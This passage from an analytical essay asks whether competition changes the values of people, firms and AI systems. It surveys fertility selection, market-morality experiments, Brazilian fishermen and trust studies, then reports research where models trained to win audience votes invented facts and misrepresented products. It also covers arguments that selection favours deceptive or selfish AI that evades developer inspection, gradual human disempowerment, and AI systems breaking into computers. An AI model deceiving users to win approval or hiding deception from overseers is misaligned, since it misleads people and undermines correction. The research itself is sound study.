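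The Hutterites' population growth has since slowed sharply. If it had continued at its earlier rate, there would have been about 165,000 Hutterites by 2020, but the actual number was probably nearer 50,000. Hutterite women now have far fewer children than their great-grandmothers did. Selection strongly favoured the Hutterites' values, but within a few generations they moved away from some of the behaviour it had favoured.

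Smaller differences in reproductive success are common. Bostrom cites evidence that Roman Catholic women had about 20 per cent more reproductive success than women of other religions, while university-educated women had 35 per cent less than women with under seven years of schooling. If a religion started with 1 per cent of the population, kept a 20 per cent advantage and never lost a child to another faith, it would reach half the population in about 25 generations, or more than six centuries.

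In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely in the foreseeable future* (2019), Jason Collins and Lionel Page argue that selection for higher fertility will eventually raise birth rates everywhere. They object that the United Nations projects fertility in rich countries as if it tended towards a fixed long-run level. Twin studies suggest that genetic differences explain some of the variation in family size in modern societies. Children from large families make up more of the next generation, so if they partly inherit their parents' tendency to have many children, average fertility should rise.

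Suppose that half of all couples have one child and the other half have three. The average couple has two children, but three quarters of the children grow up in the larger families, so the average child comes from a family with 2.5 children. If the heritability of family size is 0.2, the next generation will average 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 more children per couple. This slow increase could continue for a long time, but it needn't involve values. People might inherit a strong wish for children, but they might instead inherit high fecundity or a tendency to forget their contraception.

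Arenberg and colleagues (2022) replied in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that a high-fertility group keeps growing only if it retains enough of its children. If couples in the group average n children and a fraction k of those children adopt the group's way of life, the group grows only if nk/2 is greater than 1, ignoring early deaths and converts. The old Hutterites, with nine children per couple, could have lost three quarters of them and still grown. A group that averages three children per couple shrinks by a tenth every generation if it keeps 60 per cent of them, and grows slowly if it keeps 70 per cent.

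Converts don't necessarily stop the group from shrinking. Suppose that couples outside it average 1.4 children, that 5 per cent of those children join, and that the group still keeps 60 per cent of its own. The group then settles at about a third of the population, and the whole population falls by about 3 per cent per generation. Couples in the group have more than twice as many children as other couples, but so many of those children leave that selection stops making the group's way of life more common.

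Neither paper is directly about a deferred choice, and a group can gain influence over such a choice even if the total population doesn't grow. In the example, a group that started as 1 per cent of the population would end as a third of it. But selection through birth rates is limited when children leave the group, as they often do in open societies.

### Fast changes and costly customs

Some values have changed much faster than the plough study might suggest. Among American women aged 35 to 44, labour force participation rose from 25 per cent in 1950 to 46 per cent in 1970, and Alesina and colleagues report that social norms about women's employment began to change dramatically towards the end of that period. This 21-point rise is larger than the whole gap they associate with plough ancestry across countries. However, they find similar effects of the plough in data from the 1950s and 1960s.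 Attitudes can therefore change a lot in many countries while the differences between those countries stay about the same. For a deferred choice, the change may matter more than the differences, because people vote for what they want regardless of how it compares with what people in other countries want.

A legacy can even reverse. In the north-eastern United States, women and children did little farm work because they produced relatively little in agriculture. That left them free to take jobs in the first factories, so women there entered paid work early.

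Falling birth rates are perhaps the largest change of this kind. Natural selection had favoured people who left many descendants throughout human history, but couples in rich countries began having two children or fewer within a few generations of being able to choose. This fits Bostrom's observation that most people want sex and children, not descendants as such. Even a very long competition may thus instil only the values that led to success under the old conditions, and those values can lead to quite different behaviour when conditions change.

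Harmful customs that survive for centuries are evidence against strict competition between societies, which should have removed them. Footbinding crippled Chinese women for about a thousand years and then disappeared in a single generation. Gerry Mackie argues in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that families kept binding their daughters' feet because each feared that an unbound daughter would never find a husband. The custom ended when groups of parents pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Many of those parents may have disliked the custom for years, so its long survival is weak evidence that they valued it.

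Competition between societies may also be too slow to remove such customs. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of how often groups in New Guinea died out or dispersed. They estimated that a single custom that benefited its group would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by this process alone.

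## Does competition change people's values within a lifetime?

Competition between societies may take centuries to spread a custom, but the councillor's son came to love brick in twenty years. Researchers can look for this kind of change by comparing people who have competed with similar people who haven't. Behaviour under pressure is a poor guide to values, so a study must show that the two groups still want different things after the competition ends.

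The weakest evidence compares what people do during a contest with what they do outside one. Observing them after the contest, in a task where ruthlessness can't help them win, provides better evidence, though a difference five minutes later may only be a mood. People who have competed for years are more informative, provided their existing values didn't lead them to choose competitive work. An ideal experiment would randomly assign people to competitive or peaceful conditions for a decade or two, then test everyone in peaceful conditions. This would be very expensive and probably unethical, so researchers have looked for approximations.

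### Mice, money and markets

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on this subject, in which people chose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal research, and the laboratory would have killed them unless a participant saved them. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46 per cent were willing to let a mouse die for 10 euros. Other participants bargained in pairs, a buyer and a seller, over how to split 20 euros, and a mouse died if they agreed. Of the 36 sellers, 72 per cent were willing to accept 10 euros or less. When many people traded together, the price of a mouse's life fell steeply.

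A press release about the experiment, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), says that people "ignore their own moral standards when acting as market participants". People can ignore only standards they still have, so on this reading the traders resembled the councillor more than her son. The comparison doesn't show how they would have treated a mouse the following week.

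The falling price is also hard to interpret. *Where to look for the morals in markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2019) compared markets that harmed a third party with markets that didn't. Moral behaviour showed up as fewer trades, while prices depended mostly on how the market was organised. Someone who refuses to trade at any price may leave the price unchanged for everyone else.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, identified a more basic problem with the mouse experiment. People who decided alone did so once, but traders played ten rounds, and Falk and Szech classified each trader by the lowest price they would accept in any round. Bartling and colleagues therefore varied the market and the number of rounds separately. Their participants could share 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters donate 60 francs to pay for a leprosy patient's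 surgery in India. The table shows how many would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

| Setting | One round | Ten rounds, by lowest price accepted | Ten rounds, by median price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding without a market | 41.2% | 69.4% | 57.1% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% | 56.6% |

Comparing a single decision outside the market with ten rounds inside it reproduces the original result almost exactly, with 41 per cent outside the market and 75 per cent inside. When the number of rounds is the same, the market makes no significant difference.

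Bartling and colleagues' data suggest a milder reading than their own conclusion that repetition erodes moral values. If people's values had worn away as they played, more of them should have taken the money in later rounds, but on average behaviour stayed about the same throughout. About 40 per cent of those who made repeated decisions outside a market gave the same answer every time, and they were no more willing to take the money than people who decided once. Among the rest, whose answers varied, 89 per cent would take 10 francs or less in their least generous round, but only 42 per cent would in their most generous round. Bartling and colleagues offer moral licensing as one explanation, in which people who have behaved well feel entitled to behave worse later, though they still care about behaving well.

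### Forty-five experiments on one question

The results for the mice and the leprosy patients show how much can depend on the details of a single experiment. For *Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023), 95 research teams each designed an online experiment to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The organisers randomly selected 50 designs, and 45 of those teams delivered working software. The organisers then randomly assigned each of 18,123 participants to one of the 45 experiments, and within it to a competitive or non-competitive version.

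Competition made behaviour slightly less moral on average. When every research design was analysed the same way, the pooled effect was −0.086 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.144 to −0.027). If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave less morally than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect.

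The results varied between designs far more than sampling error can explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten, however many people took part. Competition had a clearly harmful effect in four experiments and a clearly beneficial effect in one. The teams also rated one another's designs, and the better-rated half did not show a clear effect when analysed separately.

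In 26 of the designs, participants' moral behaviour affected their chance of winning. In one, they reported how many puzzles they had solved and received a 70 pence bonus if they claimed more than a rival. People in the competitive version had more to gain by lying, so they might have lied more even if they valued honesty just as much as the other participants.

The other 19 designs removed this incentive. In one, participants first positioned sliders on a screen, and in the competitive version the best of 25 won £10. Everyone then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity, which couldn't affect the contest. In another, people received symbolic medals for their rank in a group and could afterwards pay a little to raise or lower the other members' earnings. Such designs come closer to measuring a change in what people want. Huber and colleagues found no strong evidence that the effect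 of competition depended on whether moral behaviour could influence the result, but they had too few designs to detect a moderate difference.

Even these experiments measure only what happens shortly after a brief contest among strangers. Studies of young children, whose values might be easier to change, have also produced mixed results. *Competition in Early Childhood*, a 2026 systematic review, describes one study in which children shared less with outsiders after competitive play than after cooperative play, and another that found no effect on helpfulness or on bias towards their own group.

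### Fishing alone and fishing together

In north-eastern Brazil, some fishermen have spent decades working on a lake and others at sea, about 50 kilometres away. The lake fishermen go out alone in small boats and compete for the best spots and buyers. The sea fishermen use heavy nets that require a crew, so they work in teams of two to eight and have little reason to compete as individuals. Leibbrandt, Gneezy and List (2013), in *Rise and fall of competitiveness in individualistic and collectivistic societies*, tested whether the two ways of working produce different attitudes to competition.

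In one experiment, 191 lake fishermen and 98 sea fishermen each tried ten times to throw a tennis ball into a bucket from three metres away. Before throwing, each man chose to earn either one unit of money for every success, or three units if he beat an unknown opponent and nothing if he lost. His choice had no effect on the opponent's earnings, so a wish to be kind or fair gave him no reason to avoid the contest.

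About 46 per cent of the lake fishermen chose to compete, compared with 28 per cent of the sea fishermen. The estimated gap was almost zero for men new to the work and became statistically significant at about 17 years of experience. Among men who had fished for at least 20 years, 54 per cent of the lake fishermen and 21 per cent of the sea fishermen competed. Apparently, lake fishermen become more competitive with experience, while sea fishermen become less competitive.

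This is closer to the required evidence than the experiments with mice or sliders, because the exposure lasted decades and the task, throwing a ball at a bucket, was unrelated to fishing. If the men's habits had affected only how they fished, the two groups should have made similar choices.

Self-selection could explain why the lake fishermen are more competitive, if competitive men stay on the lake while others give up. Leibbrandt and colleagues met nobody who had moved between the lake and the sea. Men who had migrated to the lake from elsewhere were about as likely to be competitive as the rest (44 and 46 per cent). Of the lake fishermen who had left or stopped fishing, 39.5 per cent were competitive, against 46.2 per cent of the others.

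Departures could explain the whole result only if they were very one-sided. If 36 of every 100 new lake fishermen would choose to compete, at least 34 of the other 64 would have to leave, and every competitive man would have to stay, for departures alone to raise the competitive share to 54 per cent. The men who actually left were much more mixed, although the sample is too small to rule out a modest contribution from selection.

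Leibbrandt and colleagues also tested women who lived in the same communities but did not fish. In both places, about 15 per cent of them chose to compete, so a general difference between lake and sea culture is unlikely to explain the men's behaviour. The fishermen's attitudes also seem not to have spread easily to the women around them. If everyone in a community voted on a postponed decision, changes in values among those who had competed would therefore shift the result less than if only they voted.

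However, the study compares fishermen with different amounts of experience instead of following the same men through their careers. Men who started fishing thirty years ago may always have differed from recent recruits. Some difference in local history might explain the pattern, though age alone can't, because experienced men were more competitive on the lake and less competitive at the sea. A man may also choose to compete because he has become more confident of winning, without liking competition more. And most of the experienced lake fishermen were still working on the lake, so nobody knows whether they would choose differently after ten years of retirement.

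### Do competing firms make workers more trusting?

Competition among firms may instead lead people to treat one another better, because workers in the same firm need to cooperate to keep it in business. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, tested this prediction using the theory of cultural group selection, which holds that norms spread if they help a group survive competition with others. Firms fail much more often than the New Guinea groups that Soltis, Boyd and Richerson studied, and workers can also learn a successful firm's norms by joining it or watching its employees.

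Francois and colleagues measured prosociality, a willingness to help or cooperate with others, mostly with a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted or you can't be too careful. They first compared 614 American workers in a 2004 survey. They counted an industry as more competitive if firms outside the largest 50 made a larger share of its sales. Workers in industries where this share was 10 percentage points higher were about 2 percentage points more likely to say that people could be trusted, after controls for personal and economic characteristics.

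This comparison alone can't rule out that trusting people prefer to work in industries with many small firms. As with the fishermen, the relationship was stronger among people who had probably worked longer, but they may not have spent that time in the same industry.

Changes in American banking law provide a better test. From the 1970s onwards, states let banks from other states operate within their borders, starting in different years. Credit became easier to get, more firms opened and more closed. Trust was not rising before the reforms and stayed flat for about three years afterwards, but then began to rise. Francois and colleagues estimate that a reform increased the share of trusting people by 1.6 percentage points a year, relative to the state's existing trend.

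Self-selection into jobs matters less here, because individual workers didn't choose when their state changed its banking law. But the reforms may have affected trust in other ways. Easier credit may have made people more prosperous or secure, for instance, and newcomers to a growing state might differ from its earlier residents. The estimate is also surprisingly large, since ten years at that pace would add 16 percentage points.

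Francois and colleagues also used a German survey that questioned the same people repeatedly, and found that workers became more trusting when they moved to more competitive industries. Because this compares workers with their own earlier answers, permanent differences between people can't explain the whole result. But self-selection could still play a part, since people choose when to move. Someone who has already become more trusting, perhaps after a happy marriage, might be more willing to leave a secure job in an industry dominated by a few large firms.

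To avoid this problem, the researchers put people in France into groups for a laboratory game and varied the amount of competition between groups. Each member could keep money or contribute it to a pool that benefited everyone in the group. In the competitive version, contributing was riskier because a losing group received nothing. People contributed more anyway, and afterwards were more likely to say that people in general can be trusted.

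The laboratory game avoids self-selection, but it exposes people to competition only briefly. The surveys cover much longer exposure, but the workers in them weren't randomly assigned to industries. Both methods link competition to greater trust, which makes a coincidence less likely, but none of the studies shows that the increase lasts after competition ends. Data on German workers who later moved to less competitive industries could test this. If their trust fell back, the effect would have lasted only as long as the competition.

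Trust also may not be a value in the sense that matters for a deferred choice. Francois and colleagues suggest that people in the laboratory saw their partners cooperate, became more confident that others would too, and extended that expectation to the wider world. This would be a change in belief, and someone can learn that most people are honest without caring more about honesty. But trustworthy behaviour may become a habit among people who expect it from one another.

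### Rivalry between groups and within them

A version of the pool game shows why the type of rivalry matters. Four people each have 10 units of money. The experimenter doubles whatever they put in the pool and divides it equally among them. Each person gets back only half a unit for every unit they contribute, so contributing always loses them money. But if everyone contributes everything, they each end up with 20 units, compared with 10 if nobody contributes.

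Now suppose that the group competes with a similar one, and every member of the group with the larger pool wins a prize of 12 units. If one more unit in the pool raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points, it adds 0.6 units to each member's expected winnings. The contributor still loses 0.5 units, as he would without the competition, so he gains 0.1 overall and would contribute even if he were selfish.

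If the same prize instead goes to the richest member of the group, contributing is worse than before. Each contributed unit costs the contributor 0.5 and gives 0.5 to each of his three rivals, so he loses one unit relative to each of them. If this reduces his chance of winning the prize by 5 percentage points, his total expected loss is 1.1 units. The prize is the same size in both contests, so the rule for winning it determines whether helping other members is rewarded or punished.

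Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, tested an extreme form of competition between groups, in which the lowest-earning groups had to stop playing. Contributions were very high. As with Falk and Szech's traders, this shows only what people do while competing. The high contributions could have come from people who cared only about staying in the game.

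Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, compared competition within groups and between groups among people who knew one another. They used an investment game, in which one player can entrust money to another, who decides how much to return. People entrusted more money under both kinds of competition than under none, but only competition within their own group made them less trustworthy. A rise in trust therefore doesn't by itself show that people have become kinder, which makes trust a weaker measure of prosociality in the study of firms.

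The Brazilian fishermen only partly fit this contrast. In *Ode to the Sea* (Gneezy, Leibbrandt and List, 2016), sea fishermen trusted one another more than lake fishermen did, cooperated more and coordinated better as a group. But rivalry between crews doesn't seem to be the cause. When Leibbrandt and colleagues let fishermen choose whether to compete in pairs against other pairs, 36 per cent in each place chose to compete. Shared work may be enough to make people cooperative, even without an outside rival.

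In a town with a long rivalry, residents might learn to rely on one another by competing with their neighbours, and to be more guarded by competing among themselves for jobs and council seats. How this affected a later vote would depend on which experience took up more of their lives and whether their goodwill extended beyond the town. Research on markets across societies suggests that goodwill can extend that far, as does the rise in trust towards people in general in Francois and colleagues' experiment. But someone could also come out of a group contest devoted to the winning side.

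### What competitors can afford

In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer explains why competition can make people behave unethically for a long time without changing their values. He assumes that a business owner values ethical conduct, but that it is a normal good, meaning something people buy more of as they get richer. If a rival cuts costs by acting unethically, prices fall and so does the owner's income. The owner can then afford less ethical conduct and may adopt the same practice.

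Suppose a kiln owner earns 100 a year and would give up as much as a tenth of his income to avoid employing children. Refusing to hire them costs him 8, so he refuses. Then a rival hires children and lowers the price of bricks, and the owner's income falls to 60. He would still give up a tenth of his income, but that is now only 6, so he hires children too. His values haven't changed, and if his income returned to 100, he would stop. Shleifer gives similar explanations for the spread of bribery, inflated company earnings, high executive pay and commercial ventures by universities.

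His discussion of bribery shows that competition spreads some kinds of misconduct more readily than others. A firm that bribes an official to reduce its taxes has lower costs, which puts pressure on its rivals to do the same, whereas a firm that must pay a bribe for a permit it was already entitled to has higher costs and a reason to complain. But both kinds can spread where senior officials sell government posts. Honest candidates can't afford the price, because only someone who intends to collect bribes can earn it back. This is selection by influence, and it could leave dishonest people in charge of a postponed decision even if nobody had become less honest.

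Shleifer nevertheless expects competition to promote ethical behaviour in the long run. Competition encourages innovation and growth, and richer societies are more willing to pay for ethical conduct, both as individuals and through governments that enforce the law. He also cites the economist Benjamin Friedman's argument that as societies grow richer, people's ethical views shift from tribal loyalties to more inclusive principles. If Friedman is right, competition changes values for the better through the wealth it creates, not through the experience of rivalry.

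Shleifer doesn't estimate how large either effect is, and the long-run argument works only if growth leaves people with money to spare. He admits that moral persuasion has little effect on a firm struggling to survive, and works better on a company with a valuable brand or a university with a large endowment. The wealth may also go to people who aren't competing. If brickmakers in three towns spend fifty years undercutting one another's prices, much of the benefit goes to their customers, who may live elsewhere, so the people whose values are most likely to change as they get richer may not be the brickmakers.

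## Does competition change AI systems and the companies that build them?

Researchers can train a language model to win a contest and then compare it with the version they started from. They can't make the same comparison with people, because a person can't be copied before competing. The researchers decide which version to train, so self-selection can't explain any difference between the two.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran such contests with two small models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. El and Zou instructed them to win people over while staying faithful to the facts supplied. The title refers to competitive success that comes with a loss of alignment, which is roughly how well an AI system's behaviour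 fits what people intend.

### Pleasing a simulated audience

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a short biography. One published example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. For each product, candidate or news story, the model being trained wrote two messages and the audience voted for one.

El and Zou used these votes in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce the winning message and the reasoning written before it, and discarded the losing message. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict what each audience member had thought of the two messages. Text feedback was slightly more effective on average, and the table shows its results on new examples of each task. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the sales pitches for misrepresentation and the other messages for figures that didn't appear in the source material.

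| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained version | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Unsupported figures | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Unsupported figures | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Unsupported figures | 1.7% | 4.8% |
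| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Unsupported figures | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language also became more common, rising from 26.7 to 29.9 per cent of Qwen's speeches and from 23.0 to 25.0 per cent of Llama's. Both models encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often.

The relative increases look larger because most of these problems were rare to begin with. The abstract reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain raised Llama's rate of misrepresentation only from 2.28 to 2.41 per cent, or about one more pitch in a thousand.

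"Disinformation" here means any number that isn't in the source. One trained model raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, which is clearly false. A correct figure would also count if it came from the model's training data instead of the source.

The commercial gains extended to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices. The harmful effects depended more on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populism still rose by almost a fifth on average. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, so training on their feedback might cause less harm.

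The study compares each trained model with its untrained version, not with a model trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change might come from training a model on its own writing, whether or not that writing had won. The mouse experiment had a similar flaw.

### Has the model come to want something else?

When the audience picks one of two pitches, it selects among messages. The model, however, adapts, because training changes the model itself, and the change remains after the contest ends. A trader who behaved badly in a market can go home and behave well, but the trained model will presumably keep exaggerating until someone trains it again.

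Even a lasting change in behaviour may not be a change in values. The model may have picked up a style that customers like, with invented details as a by-product. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. It may have done this because it valued accuracy less, or only because sales pitches that name a material tend to win.

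El and Zou tested the trained model only on further examples of the tasks it had trained for. A better test would use tasks in which exaggeration brings no advantage, such as writing a safety notice or listing a product's faults for its manufacturer. El and Zou cite Betley and colleagues, who found that models trained on narrow sets of unsafe examples also behaved harmfully in unrelated situations. This shows that such effects can spread, but those examples were harmful from the start, whereas El and Zou's audience chose what it liked.

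Other contests between models might spread better habits. El and Zou mention research in which repeated interaction produced cooperation and social norms. In one such study, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes found that cooperation developed much more in populations of some models than others. This research fits Millidge's view that competition can reward kindness when agents meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. El and Zou's models had no such relationship with their audience, which voted once on each pair of messages and never learned whether the watch case was silicone.

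### Can developers select against selfishness?

Before these experiments, Hendrycks (2023) had argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will spread bad traits among AI systems. Natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, he wrote, and species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones. If the same holds for artificial agents, the most successful may pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

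*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates this argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. By this definition, an AI system is selfish if it helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand, and so harder to control, even if it wants only to be useful to the engineers who asked for help. Selection can therefore favor selfish traits without favoring selfish values.

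The main objection is that developers, unlike nature, choose which systems to copy. People bred dogs to be friendly to humans, and a company that catches a model deceiving its users can retrain or discard it. Suppose deceptive models would spread 1.25 times as fast as honest ones if nobody checked. If developers catch and discard a fraction d of the deceptive models in each generation, the deceptive models grow 1.25(1 − d) times as fast as the honest ones. This is less than 1 whenever d is above 20 per cent, so even fairly poor inspection would make deception rarer. If deceptive models would otherwise spread four times as fast, developers would have to catch more than 75 per cent of them.

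This objection is strong while deception is easy to detect, but the models that escape inspection will tend to be the ones that hide it best, so d may fall over time. Developers also have to want to inspect for the trait, and competition affects what they want. El and Zou deliberately selected models for winning votes and told them to be truthful, yet invented figures usually became more common. Deliberate selection by the developer can work, since OpenAI's system refused the job when they tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material. But they met no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

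### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through many small improvements in AI, without any system seizing power. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers and voters. If AI systems take over those roles, competition may reward institutions that respond less to what people want.

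Such institutions may also start to shape human preferences instead of serving them. El and Zou describe one way this could happen, in which models trained to produce messages that people like gradually gain influence over what people like. Competition among machines would then be changing what humans want. Voters might keep every formal power over a deferred choice but use it to ask for what a more successful advertiser had taught them to want.

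*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. A few companies could interrupt that progress if they were willing to, and competition may change how willing they are.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This commitment applied regardless of what its competitors did.

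Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It now separates the measures it will take regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry.

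Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models powerful enough to compress two years of AI progress into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, all competitors at that level can make such an argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

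Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company might also be unable to provide the strictest safeguards, since the research organisation RAND had described one relevant security standard as "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

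Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the Wall Street Journal attributed the change to Anthropic's policy to competitive pressures. He thinks this explanation is oversimplified but doesn't seem wrong. He adds that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments.

### Changed values or changed constraints

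By its own account, Anthropic is in the councillor's position. It still wants the risk of catastrophe to be low but no longer thinks pausing alone would achieve this. Its reasons are about what rivals and governments will do, so the values behind the policy could be the same as in 2023. Shleifer's kiln owner likewise changed his practices without changing his values.

The councillor's son could have given the same explanation. If a company's leaders come to value being ahead for its own sake, they will find arguments for staying ahead persuasive and may offer them sincerely. Readers can't tell from the text of a policy which explanation is right.

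The conditional promises are more useful, because they resemble asking the town's residents what they would do with the meadow if the neighbours vanished. If Anthropic gained a long lead and then delayed at great expense, that would be good evidence that its values had survived. If it gained the lead and found reasons to continue, the case that its values had changed would be much stronger. But Anthropic itself judges whether the conditions hold, and they may not hold often. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a forum post by StanislavKrym (2026), quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

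An outside researcher could also gather evidence inside the company by asking staff confidentially what they would do if every rival stopped, then comparing their answers with records from 2023. Comparing long-serving employees with recent recruits might help separate adaptation from selection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits joined because of Anthropic's responsible practices. If so, hiring may have helped preserve its original aims.

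Ownership could have the opposite effect. Anthropic began selling shares to the public in November 2026, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes continuing pressure to satisfy Wall Street while maintaining its safety values. However, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) expects a special class of shares to leave the founders largely in charge. New investors might therefore affect how much the company can spend before they affect who makes its decisions.

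### Delays that no promise required

Companies halted or delayed new AI models several times in 2026. In September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

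Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News, and introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models to research their successors. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over a rival. The company took these steps nine months after giving up its promise to pause, while it still had rivals.

These decisions count against the view that competition had left AI companies unwilling to sacrifice anything for safety. They are weaker evidence about the companies' motives, because the incentives for caution had changed. Several companies' AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during the year, and public concern had grown, so a company that cared only about its reputation or future regulation might also have slowed down.

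Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, objects that outsiders never saw the original training date and can't check the new one. Anthropic also released other models on schedule, including two shortly before its shares began trading. The share price rose by about 7 per cent on the morning the delay became news, although index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. A delay that investors reward is weak evidence of what the company would give up for safety.

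The same post contains some of the best evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, which warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the blogger accepts that something was delayed. He also relays Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. If that is accurate, the company was sacrificing its lead in the same month that it withdrew its promise to make such a sacrifice. Dropping the promise would then be poor evidence that its values had changed, but the claim comes from Amodei himself, who made it months afterwards.

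Other critics think the delays are too short given the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. People who want to avoid catastrophe can disagree about how long to delay, so favoring a short delay doesn't prove that someone values safety less.

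### Can rivals compete to be careful?

Amodei also argues that competition can spread good practices, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic makes a similar claim about its original policy, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

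This mechanism is plausible and resembles the way workers spread a successful firm's norms. But a company can copy a safety practice only to attract staff, or drop one under pressure even though it still cares about safety. If the practice only helps with recruitment, it may disappear when recruits stop asking for it. It could last longer if the people it attracted came to make the company's decisions.

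In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also races to build more powerful AI, which encourages its rivals not only to copy its safeguards but also to race. Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence over the others but also accelerates the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

Outsiders may soon be able to check more of that record. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts with access similar to an employee's. If they recorded planned training dates in advance, and then the reasons staff gave for any change, they could establish whether a delay was real and what the company expected to lose by it. The most informative delays would be those that Anthropic expected to lose a lot from and did not plan to publicise.

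## Can later reflection correct values that competition has changed?

A record of a company's decisions might show that competition had changed what its leaders wanted, but it wouldn't restore their earlier values. People who favour a deferred choice can still hope that reflection will. The town's council debated at length before giving the meadow to brickmaking, but with another century of peace, better information and wiser advisers, it might have decided differently. If so, reflection would have undone the change, and premise 4 of the argument against relying on a deferred choice is false.

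### Two plans for judging later

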